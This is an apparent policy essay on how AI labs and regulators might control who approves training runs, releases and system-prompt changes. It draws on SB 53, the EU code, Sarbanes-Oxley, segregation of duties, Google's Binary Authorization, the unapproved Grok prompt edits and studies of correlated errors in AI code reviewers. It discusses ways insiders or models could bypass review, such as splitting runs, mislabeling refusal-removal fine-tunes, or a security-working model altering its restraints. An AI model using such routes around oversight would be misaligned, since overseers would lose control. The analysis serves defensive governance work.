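SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish, implement and comply with a framework. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or to use one extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures staff follow the process. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for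 each violation.

Labs have a duty to comply with a text they wrote themselves, so a lab with a precise policy takes on more legal risk than one with a vague policy. Anthropic's chief executive would clearly breach its policy by clearing a Risk Report without the Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's policy calls for approval by the "appropriate governance function", so it would be hard to show that the wrong person or body had approved a model.

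SB 53 also sets no standard for design effectiveness, the auditors' term for whether a control would work if people followed it, although this question is central to Sarbanes-Oxley. The law does cover operating effectiveness, meaning whether people in fact followed the control, by requiring labs to comply with their frameworks. Suppose a lab's framework has one executive approve every model after reading a two-page summary. If the executive reads the summary and signs every time, the lab has complied, even if the summary could never have revealed a dangerous model. Under section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley, management would also have to judge whether such a control was good enough.

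SB 53 is also weak on training. It requires developers to address risks from internal use, including a model getting around human oversight, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company called for amendments that would require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish frameworks, as California does, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have regulated the deployment decision itself, by prohibiting a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause was removed when the governor negotiated changes that brought the text closer to California's. Illinois has added a duty to commission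 outside audits, starting in 2028.

The European Union asks more of labs' internal decision-making than any of the three states. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice sets out one way to do so. Companies that sign the code promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its systemic risks acceptable. They must also make named parts of the organisation responsible for overseeing, managing and monitoring risk, and for providing assurance that the process works. The senior person who monitors risk can't also run the research or product work that creates it. This is segregation of duties, and no other rule in these laws and codes limits who inside a lab may hold which job.

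The code has gaps too. It is voluntary, although the AI Act's duties are mandatory. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act also excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the extent of regulators' authority over training runs is open to dispute. Each company still judges for itself which risks are acceptable. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, shows how a lab might write its procedure to fit the code. OpenAI's version for regulators assigns European oversight to the board of its Irish subsidiary and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company approves deployments.

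### What a stock market listing would change

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta are listed companies, and they have assessed their internal control over financial reporting every year that they have been building large AI models. Being listed does not legally require them to have anyone approve a training run, and it would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to do so if they listed.

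A public listing creates some overlap between a lab's financial audit and its approval of training runs, for example in how the lab accounts for costs. American accounting rules let a company record some spending on software for its own use as an asset, but only after management has authorised the project and committed the money. If a lab recorded part of a $400 million training run as an asset, its auditor would check the approval record for the date and amount, but would have no reason to ask whether the approvers had read a forecast of the model's hacking ability.

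Sarbanes-Oxley's disclosure rules are also relevant to AI labs. The executives who certify a listed company's reports under section 302 are responsible for its "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to them in time to tell investors. A break-in by the company's own model could be such information, so the lab would need a way for engineers' reports to reach the executives. Investors would still learn of the failure only after it had happened.

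The SEC once tried to apply a law on accounting controls to a company's software security. Russian intelligence officers broke into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and made an unauthorised change to production by hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, its network-management program. As many as 18,000 customers installed the updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security. Part of its case rested on a 1977 law that requires public companies to keep "internal accounting controls", which must, among other things, allow access to assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC argued that SolarWinds' software and source code were assets, so its poor access controls broke the law.

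If that argument had succeeded, the SEC could have treated a listed AI lab's weak control over who can copy or alter its model weights as a violation, since the weights may be the lab's most valuable asset. But on July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the claim. He read "accounting" to mean financial accounting, so the law covers controls over a company's transactions and books, not cybersecurity in general. He also dismissed a claim about disclosure controls, because SolarWinds had a system for escalating incidents, and mistakes in using it didn't prove the system deficient.

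Judge Engelmayer allowed one important fraud claim to proceed. SolarWinds had posted a statement on its website describing strong password and access practices, and the SEC alleged that the company knew the description was false. The SEC dropped what was left of the case in November 2025 without receiving any payment and cannot refile it, so no appeals court ruled on the accounting question. Engelmayer's reading doesn't bind other courts, but a regulator would need some confidence to try the same theory on an AI lab.

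The surviving claim may matter more for approvals. A listed lab that tells investors two officers review every model, when one of them signs without looking, could be sued for fraud. That risk gives the lab a reason to follow its published procedure. It also gives the lab a reason to publish less, as SB 53 does.

### Proposals to borrow from financial regulation

Several proposals would copy different parts of financial regulation. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026), a preprint, would copy four: personal certification by executives, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It argues that AI companies resemble public companies before 2002 because they report on themselves and know far more than their readers, and their executives face no personal penalty for misleading those readers. Much of its evidence concerns chatbots, including suicides linked to conversations with them,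 so it adds two rules that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lacks. Companies would have to disclose the human-like features they design into their products, and they could not escape blame by treating an AI as a legal person.

The preprint is mainly about false claims to the public, so it draws more on the Act's treatment of disclosure than on change management. Certification works in finance partly because accounting standards define what a correct figure is. No comparable standard defines "safe enough to deploy", so an executive who certified in good faith that a model was safe enough could rarely be proved wrong. A narrower certificate would be easier to enforce. For instance, an executive could certify that the lab launched no training run above a given size without the approvals its policy requires, and an auditor could check this against the computing cluster's logs.

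Other proposals would create a self-regulatory organisation. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and fines them, under the SEC's supervision. A version for AI could set a common format for approval records and send the same inspectors to every lab, so that the labs' procedures could be compared. FINRA's authority depends on a law requiring nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. An AI organisation would have little power over a lab that could leave whenever it disliked a finding.

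The small number of frontier AI labs is also a problem. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one with little loss of fees. An organisation for frontier AI might have a dozen members, and the largest would provide much of its budget. The American accounting profession's record of regulating itself before 2002 is a warning.

California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a related design in which the state would license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in court. Labs would have a reason to join voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

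A lab could also set up something like an independent agency inside itself, with its own budget and a head whom the chief executive can't dismiss. Banks have partial versions of this. At the largest American banks, the chief risk officer must report to both a board committee and the chief executive, and internal auditors report to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett applied the banks' arrangement to AI developers. In his version, the teams that build models manage the risks first, a separate risk function challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. The European code divides jobs in much the same way.

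Labs already have parts of this. Anthropic's Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewer, and OpenAI's board committee can block a release. But both get most of their information from management, whereas a bank's internal auditors can sample loans and read the files themselves. The equivalent at a lab would be a permanent staff that answers to the board. They would have direct access to the cluster's job logs and be entitled to ask the people who launched a run who had approved it.

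## Who may propose, build, approve and release

If one engineer proposes, approves and launches a training run and also keeps its logs, an auditor learns little by asking who approved it. Segregation of duties is meant to prevent this. Under FISCAM's SD.01, an organisation identifies conflicting duties, separates them with access controls, and adds other safeguards where it can't separate them.

### GAO's rules

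FISCAM lists 19 IT duties that may conflict, from designing software to monitoring logs, and GAO gives some rules for separating them. Programmers should not be able to move code into production and should have no access to production software or data. Security administrators, who decide what each account may do, should not also administer changes to applications, databases or networks. No system administrator should run the logging software or review its reports. Under that rule, a database administrator at the subscription company who edited a contract's end date directly could not delete the log entry that shows the edit. Users should not be able to change a system's code, and only users, not IT staff, should start transactions or authorise changes to transaction data.

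GAO expects access controls to enforce the separation of duties, so auditors examine what each account can do as well as the written policy. They also consider whether authorised users could bypass the workflow. Organisations often use a matrix to record which duties conflict, and GAO expects the reasons to be explained clearly enough for the people affected to understand the risk.

Organisations too small to separate every duty need compensating controls, which limit the harm when another control is missing or weak. GAO's examples are a supervisor's review of the work and later monitoring of the logs. If a company's only programmer also installs the programs, the finance director could receive an automatic list of installations and compare it with the approved tickets. Management has to approve each exception, keep its paperwork current and accept the remaining risk. Both of GAO's examples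 can happen after the event, too late to undo a theft of model weights.

### A duty matrix for an AI lab

The matrix below applies GAO's approach to eight duties at a lab. "No" means one person with both duties could start or release something alone, or hide that they had done so. "Check" means the combination is acceptable with a compensating control.

| | Propose run | Configure run | Launch run | Evaluate model | Approve run or release | Change live model or prompt | Administer permissions |
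|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configure run | Yes | | | | | | |
| Launch run | Check | Check | | | | | |
| Evaluate model | No | No | Check | | | | |
| Approve run or release | No | No | No | Check | | | |
| Change live model or prompt | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | | |
| Administer permissions | No | No | No | No | No | No | |
| Review logs | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |

| Incompatible duties | What one person could do with both |
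|---|---|
| Evaluate, and propose or configure | Train the model on the test questions, or leave out the test it would fail |
| Approve, and propose, configure or launch | Authorise their own run |
| Change the live model, and configure | Put an untested checkpoint in front of users |
| Change the live model, and evaluate | Install a model that failed and report that it passed |
| Change the live model, and approve | Release a model before anyone else knows |
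| Administer permissions, and anything else | Give themselves whichever duty they lack |
| Review logs, and anything else | Ignore the evidence of what they did |

Read strictly, GAO's rule for programmers would also bar the engineers who configure a run from launching it. But engineers restart long runs at all hours, and waiting for a colleague each time would leave thousands of chips idle. The cluster's check of the configuration hash can serve as the compensating control. Evaluators need to launch their own test jobs, so someone else should confirm that they tested the right checkpoint. An evaluator who also approves releases is reviewing their own work, and needs a second approver who did none of the testing.

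A lab that uses none of the "Check" combinations needs at least six people per run. One proposes and configures the run, another launches it and later installs the model, and the other four each have one duty: evaluating, approving, administering permissions or reviewing logs. A researcher can propose one run and evaluate a colleague's, as long as the software grants permissions separately for each run. Administering permissions and reviewing logs should be permanent jobs, because the people who do them have power over every run.

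### Two unapproved changes to Grok

Changing the live system prompt belongs in the matrix because an edit takes seconds, needs no training run and can affect every user. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before each conversation. In the first half of 2025, somebody twice changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, without approval.

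In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin concluded that "the system is working as it should".

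He was partly right about detection, since xAI let users see the prompt and they caught the edit, but only after it had gone live. Culture is also a weak explanation, because the newcomer's understanding of xAI wouldn't have mattered if the software had required a second person's approval.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reprints xAI's statement that an unauthorised modification had violated its policies and that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". xAI didn't name the person or explain how they bypassed the review.

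xAI promised three fixes. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Only the added checks would separate duties. The other two measures would help people notice a bad prompt sooner.

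Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports xAI's explanation that an update to other code had brought in old instructions, and that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. This looks like an error rather than an insider's act. A check on edits to the prompt file could easily miss instructions that reach the model by another route. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noted that some of the text xAI blamed was missing from its published prompt history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, so this promised fix also depended on somebody remembering to make the updates.

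Users of some other chatbots had even less information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed nothing about the system prompts of their frontier systems.

### How software can enforce a second approval

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the company stops an employee from changing production alone. Borg runs programs on Google's computing clusters. An engineer other than the author must first approve a code change. A build system then produces the program and signs a certificate recording which source code went into it. The employees who request the build can't tamper with this system. When someone tries to run the program, Borg checks the certificate against a policy for that service. If the code or its settings didn't come through the required process, Borg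 won't start the program, even if the person is otherwise authorised to run it.

Google also blocks less obvious ways around review. Settings that an engineer would otherwise type in at launch go through the same review as code. Changes to the policy need review too, so nobody can simply switch the requirement off. Software rechecks running jobs at least once a day. Staff can override the block in an emergency, but doing so alerts the central security team.

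If xAI had kept Grok's prompt under a system like this, the February employee would have needed a colleague's approval to change it. Google designed the control to guard against people acting alone and stolen accounts, but two engineers who conspired could still approve each other's changes. Google launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Google Cloud, so software has to do the checking. Google has also used the system to automate many of the checks its Sarbanes-Oxley compliance staff used to make by hand.

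Google makes an exception for machine-learning code that researchers revise repeatedly. It considers human review before deployment a poor fit for such code and uses alternative controls, which it doesn't describe. The exception is reasonable for small experiments, because a researcher may start dozens of jobs in a day, but it would be hard to justify for a run that occupies a large cluster for two months. A lab could let small jobs start freely and require a matching approval above a set amount of computing power. It would have to count all the computing that went into a model, or an insider could split a large run into many small ones, each continuing from the last checkpoint.

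Google put the main ideas into an open standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Its *Source* requirements have four levels. The first requires a version control system, such as the subscription company's code repository. The second adds a history that is hard to falsify, and the third requires software to enforce the organisation's own rules. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main copy of the code.

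At the fourth level, approval applies to the final version, so a programmer can't get harmless code approved and then add to it. Moving approved code to a different project requires a new review. Reviewers must see a clear comparison of the old and new versions. If an organisation switches off a control, it can claim continuous enforcement only from the date it switches the control back on.

These rules suit a system prompt well because a reviewer can read a changed sentence in seconds. Nobody can make sense of a comparison between two sets of billions of model weights, so approvers have to judge the training code, the data and the test results instead. SLSA's source levels also cover only the place where the code is stored. Google's check at launch is still needed because a company could reach the fourth level and remain exposed if one engineer could point the live chatbot at a different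 prompt.

### Who picks the approver

Two-person review protects against an insider only if the second person might refuse. Suppose 30 people at a lab are eligible to approve a run, and 3 of them would approve anything, perhaps out of friendship or fear. A requester who knows which 3 they are and can pick the approver will always succeed. If software assigns one approver at random, the chance of success falls to 3/30, or 10 percent. If it assigns two different people who must both agree, the chance is 3/30 × 2/29, or about 0.7 percent.

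These figures assume that the requester isn't in the pool and can't influence the draw. They also assume that the other 27 approvers would recognise a bad request and refuse it, even under pressure from a colleague. Careless approvers would make all the random-draw figures worse.

The requester must also get only one attempt. Someone who could withdraw a refused request and resubmit it would have a 65 percent chance of approval within ten tries if one approver were chosen at random, and about a 7 percent chance if two were. Refusals should therefore stay on the record where the next approver can see them. An administrator who could add friends to the approver pool would make the random selection useless, which is another reason that people who propose runs should not control permissions.

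Random assignment can make mistakes harder to catch. An honest requester would often choose the colleague who knows the subject best, but the person assigned at random may not understand the proposal.

### When few people can judge the run

A lab may have only a handful of people who can judge a frontier run, and they may well have helped design it. A small pool is also risky because a couple of bad approvers make up a large share of it. Suppose that 5 of the 30 approvers have the necessary expertise, and that those 5 include 2 of the 3 who would agree to anything. One specialist drawn at random would then approve a bad request 40 percent of the time, and two specialists would both approve it 10 percent of the time.

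However, most duties in the matrix don't require this expertise. A security engineer can check that the job matches its approved configuration, stays within its compute budget and gives only the listed people access to the weights. The lab could therefore draw one approver from the 5 specialists and one from the other 25, only 1 of whom would approve whatever they were asked to. The chance that both approvers would do so falls to 40 percent × 4 percent, or 1.6 percent.

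That figure holds only for requests that a non-specialist could recognise as bad, such as giving an unexplained outsider access to the weights. If the problem is a subtle flaw in the training data, the second approver adds almost nothing and the chance is back to 40 percent. For the largest runs, it would be sensible to require two specialists and a non-specialist. A lab without two specialists independent of the project could bring in an outside one or record an exception with compensating controls, as GAO expects of organisations short of staff.

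### AI agents as authors and reviewers

AI agents pose a harder problem because GAO's rules assume the author and the reviewer are people. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes roughly 90 percent of the code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and that nobody keeps a complete picture of that code in their head. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company's developers produced on average eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. Anthropic thinks this overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have more code to check.

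The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new constraint. In response, Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer examine every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that human approval on the Claude Code team now depends on a change's risk.

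In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026) write that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that staff later undo). This is a sensible target for catching errors, which tend to show up as one or the other, but a poor guide to protection against sabotage, because a well-hidden back door may cause neither until somebody uses it.

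Many companies let AI agents check their own work. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14 percent had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

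This counts as a second review only if the reviewer doesn't make the same mistakes as the author. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, 4 percent get past both when their misses are independent, and 20 percent when they miss the same faults.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models therefore won't necessarily be more independent reviewers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to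 0.3.

The same pattern appears in code, though variety still helps somewhat. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programs that people had written separately for the same task often failed on the same inputs. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together in 429 cases, against about 115 expected by chance. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 percent when one model wrote all the programs.

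*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one of two experiments that tested review directly, used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model together found 64 of the errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. Both models missed the other 65, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small and had one author, and software decided which findings matched the planted errors.

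In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and correct solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. Claude's corrections raised the success rate of GPT-5.5's solutions from 72 to 90 percent. The success rate of Claude's solutions stayed at 91 percent when Claude reviewed them and fell to 83 percent when GPT-5.5 did. Review by a different model can therefore make the work worse if the reviewer isn't good enough at the task.

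The evidence suggests that a different model is useful as a second reviewer but far from independent. This evidence concerns unintentional mistakes by models that newer ones have since replaced. Neither review experiment tested whether an AI reviewer could catch a person or model deliberately hiding something.

For segregation of duties, a lab should count all copies of a model as one person, because a misleading request that fools one copy would probably fool the others. SLSA is stricter and defines a trusted person as a human. If an AI agent submits a change under its own account, two people have to approve it. Otherwise an engineer could tell an agent to write the change and then approve it without anyone else's review.

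The standard lets organisations exempt a "trusted robot", but only if no one person can change its identity or code. A lab's own reviewing model would meet that condition only if no single researcher could change its weights or prompt. The researchers who train the model are also among the people whose work it reviews.

Two human approvals for every change would take a great deal of reviewers' time at eight times the old volume of code. A lab could require two approvals for changes to the code that launches large runs, grants permissions, keeps logs and sets system prompts, and rely more on AI review for the rest.

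## Sorting changes by risk

Reviewers have limited time, so a lab that wants several people to approve its most dangerous changes must first identify those changes. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake in approval processes, because reviewers then can't concentrate on the few changes that need close attention.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

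Many organisations use ITIL's three classes of change. The IRS's *Change Management Policy* (2026), which covers the US tax agency's computers, gives the usual definitions. A standard change is low-risk and follows a pre-authorised procedure. A normal change needs its own assessment and authorisation before anyone carries it out. An emergency change takes a faster route because it fixes or prevents a serious breakdown. At the subscription company, adding a public holiday to the billing calendar could be a standard change, the new revenue formula was a normal change, and fixing a program that charged every customer twice would be an emergency change.

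The class determines who has to approve the change, so anyone who can choose the class can also choose how much scrutiny the change gets.

Under Virginia Tech's *Operational Change Management Standard*, authorised staff can repeat a pre-approved procedure as often as they need without a new risk assessment, but they must record each use. High-risk procedures can never be pre-approved. Stanford University's *Change Types* requires that, before a change can be pre-approved, it has gone through the normal route at least three to five times without problems and staff can repeat it without deviation. The change then becomes a template with blanks for details such as a server name or version number.

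Five successful runs are weak evidence that a change is safe. A change that goes wrong one time in ten still has a 59 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row. The track record mainly shows that staff know the procedure, so the template has to keep the risk low by limiting what staff can do with it.

A pre-approved change usually loses that status by failing. Under Virginia Commonwealth University's *Change Management System Process Guide* (2016), the change advisory board reviews any pre-approved change that fails and decides whether it stays on the list. This works for errors that break something, but it does little against an insider who uses an approved template to loosen a safety filter, because nothing breaks to prompt a review.

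### Scoring likelihood and impact

*Risk Rating Criteria*, from EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, sets out the simplest scoring method. Staff rate how likely a change is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, each from 1 to 4, and multiply the two. Scores of 1 and 2 are low risk, 3 and 4 medium, 6 to 9 high, and 12 and 16 extreme.

With this method, an unlikely failure that would seriously damage the whole service scores 4, the same as a frequent failure that hardly matters. That may be tolerable if staff can restore the service. But when the possible harm is irreversible, as with stolen weights, a lab should set the level of approval by impact alone.

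Longer questionnaires need a way to combine the answers. VCU adds up points from 11 answers, for a total between 18 and 75. Suppose a practised team makes a quick overnight change to one department's system, and the change's only drawback is that it weakens security. The security answer raises the total from the minimum of 18 to 27. VCU classes the change as low risk, so it needs one business day's notice and no review by the board.

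In ICMI's *A Risk Management Approach to Transform Change Management*, Cyrus Howells recalls a hospital change board that had 30 minutes a day for 10 to 20 requests, most labelled high priority and low risk. The hospital introduced nine questions, each scored from 1 to 3, and multiplied the scores so that no single question would decide the result. Howells reports shorter meetings and a significant drop in the most serious incidents, but gives no incident figures. A change with the worst answer to one question and the best answer to the other eight scores 3 out of a possible 19,683.

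Virginia Tech sets a change's risk level by its highest score on any of six questions. A change that staff can neither test properly nor easily reverse is therefore high-risk, whatever the other answers are. This rule suits an AI lab best, because one property, such as missing safety training, can make an otherwise ordinary change dangerous. But each extra question gives harmless changes another way to reach the top risk level, so the lab has to limit how many it asks.

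### Three tiers for an invented lab

A hypothetical AI lab might launch 5 frontier-scale training runs and make 60 major deployment changes and 3,000 routine changes a year. That is a small number by the standards of finance. Firms in a review by Britain's financial regulator averaged 35,000 changes each in 2019, according to The Full FX's *FCA Highlights Risks of Technological Change*. The firms' own labels had some predictive value, since changes they called major were more than twice as likely to cause an incident.

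The lab sorts changes into routine, major and frontier tiers. A change is routine only if it fits a pre-approved template. Otherwise it is at least major. Small experiments don't count as changes unless they save an altered copy of a frontier model. The factors below can raise a change's tier, and if they give different tiers, the highest applies.

| Applies to | Factor | Effect on the tier |
|---|---|---|
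| Run | New computing since the model's last frontier approval | Major from 10^24 operations, frontier above 10^25 |
| Run | Expected capability gain | Frontier if the forecast for a dangerous skill exceeds every model the lab has tested |
| Run | Sensitive data, such as virology papers | At least major |
| Run | Altered or missing safety training | At least major |
| Run | New training method | Up one tier, but only if the run is already major |
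| Deployment | New tools or permissions, or more computing per answer | At least major |
| Deployment | Removal of a safeguard | At least major |
| Deployment | Internal use in AI research or security | At least major |
| Deployment | Number of users | None alone; more users mean a slower, staged release |

The imaginary 60-day run on 20,000 chips would take about 4 × 10^25 operations if each chip completed 400 trillion a second.

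Seven of the nine factors can raise a tier on their own. For example, removing a safeguard or the safety training gives people access to dangerous abilities the model already has, and a model that does security work inside the lab may be able to change the systems meant to restrain it. The other two factors, the number of users and a new training method, shouldn't raise a tier alone. Almost every change to a popular product reaches everyone who uses it, so thousands of harmless changes would become major. A new training method makes the capability forecast less reliable, but researchers try new methods in small experiments all the time.

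| | Frontier run | Major change | Routine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 5 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Approver | Two specialists and a non-specialist from outside the project | One specialist and one non-specialist from outside the project | Software, once a colleague confirms that the change fits its template |
| Evidence | Full approval record, capability forecast and a dissenting report | Test results for the exact version, safeguards affected, back-out plan | Template number and automated test results |
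| Decision due | 20 business days | 5 business days, or 20 if the change needs new tests for dangerous capabilities | Same day |
| Approval lapses | If the run hasn't started within 60 days | After 30 days | When the template expires, after 12 months |
| Reviewer hours each | 300 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Reviewer hours a year | 1,500 | 1,440 | 1,140, including upkeep of templates |

The 20-day limit has precedents. VCU requires 20 business days' notice for its riskiest changes. The safety chapter of the European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. If the approvers miss the deadline, the change doesn't go ahead. Otherwise people could get risky changes through by submitting them just before a holiday. An urgent change keeps its risk tier even when its approval process is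 shortened.

The hours are assumptions. For a frontier run, the three approvers spend 40 hours each on the launch decision and 30 hours each on whether to release the finished model. The dissenting report takes 60 hours, and checks during the run take 30. For a major change, the two approvers spend 8 hours each, a security engineer spends 7, and someone else spends an hour classifying the change. A mid-sized run and the deployment it leads to count together as one major change. Confirming that 3,000 routine changes fit their templates takes 750 hours. Renewing 60 templates takes 240 hours, and rechecking the classification of 150 randomly chosen changes takes 150.

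The total is 4,080 hours, or the work of about two and a half full-time reviewers, not counting the people who test the models. If every routine change got the review of a major one, the lab would need about 45 more reviewers. Moving 150 routine changes a year into the major tier would add 3,600 hours and nearly double the workload. *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change*, the law firm Morgan Lewis's commentary on the British review, recommends automating the approval of smaller changes.

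### Three test cases

A researcher at the invented lab wants to fine-tune a frontier model (train it a little further) so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The job needs 64 chips for 10 hours. There is a good reason to do this, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. Under Samwald and colleagues' code, companies are to give evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model if one exists.

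The job uses 1/45,000 of the computing in the hypothetical 60-day run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The job would be routine if judged by computing alone. Including the original training in the total doesn't help, because a harmless fine-tune of the same model, such as one to improve its French, would have almost the same total. The altered safety training makes the job major, and the approvers should ask who will have access to the copy and when the lab will delete it.

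The box for altered safety training only helps if researchers tick it honestly. A dishonest researcher could call the job a "tone adjustment", and the job's size doesn't reveal what the model will learn. The lab could therefore run a short automated refusal test on every altered copy before anyone can use it.

The second case is a training run of 4 × 10^25 operations that repeats an earlier model's recipe with fresher data. Its compute alone puts it in the frontier tier. It belongs there because it creates another set of weights that the lab must protect, and because the forecast could still be wrong. Even if the first three to five such runs went smoothly, too much would be at stake to pre-approve later ones.

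But the approvers can reuse much of the earlier analysis, and the review might take half the usual 300 hours. The European code has a similar concession, which lets a company skip outside evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If the older model stops counting as safe, the company has six months to find another suitable model for comparison or do the outside evaluation it skipped. The lab can use this concession only after training, when it has scores to compare.

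The third case is a one-line change to a system prompt. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and to be similarly brief between steps. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After the release, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3 percent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the line four days after it went live.

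A threshold based on computing power would miss this edit, which also removed no safeguard and added no tool. The edit would still be major at the invented lab, because a template could cover a new date or product name but not a free-text instruction about how the model should behave.

The higher tier would have prevented Anthropic's mistake only if it required the broader tests. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it is adding a waiting period and a gradual release. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in February 2025 also made a small, well-intentioned change, but a person would have had to read that edit to catch the problem, because tests of programming ability would have missed it.

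### Compute thresholds in law

Current laws use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models and developers they cover. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company can contest this presumption and that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10^26, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The hypothetical 60-day run would exceed the European threshold but not the American ones.

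Training compute has practical advantages for sorting changes by risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers can estimate it before training and that data centre operators may be able to verify it. The report concludes that compute thresholds may work best as a first filter and advises against using them alone. A lab has the same reasons to treat compute as one factor among several, especially since there is so little other evidence before a run starts.

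The thresholds don't cover inference, the computing a model uses to answer requests. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a capability that would normally take 10^26 operations of training. A model trained with only 10^24 might reach it by reasoning for longer or making many attempts at each answer. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 to make it faster, users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change. Raising such a setting can make a model more capable without further training.

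A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today and cites a projection of about 30 by 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028. The invented lab would have to review its own threshold each year, or its most experienced approvers would spend their time on ordinary runs.

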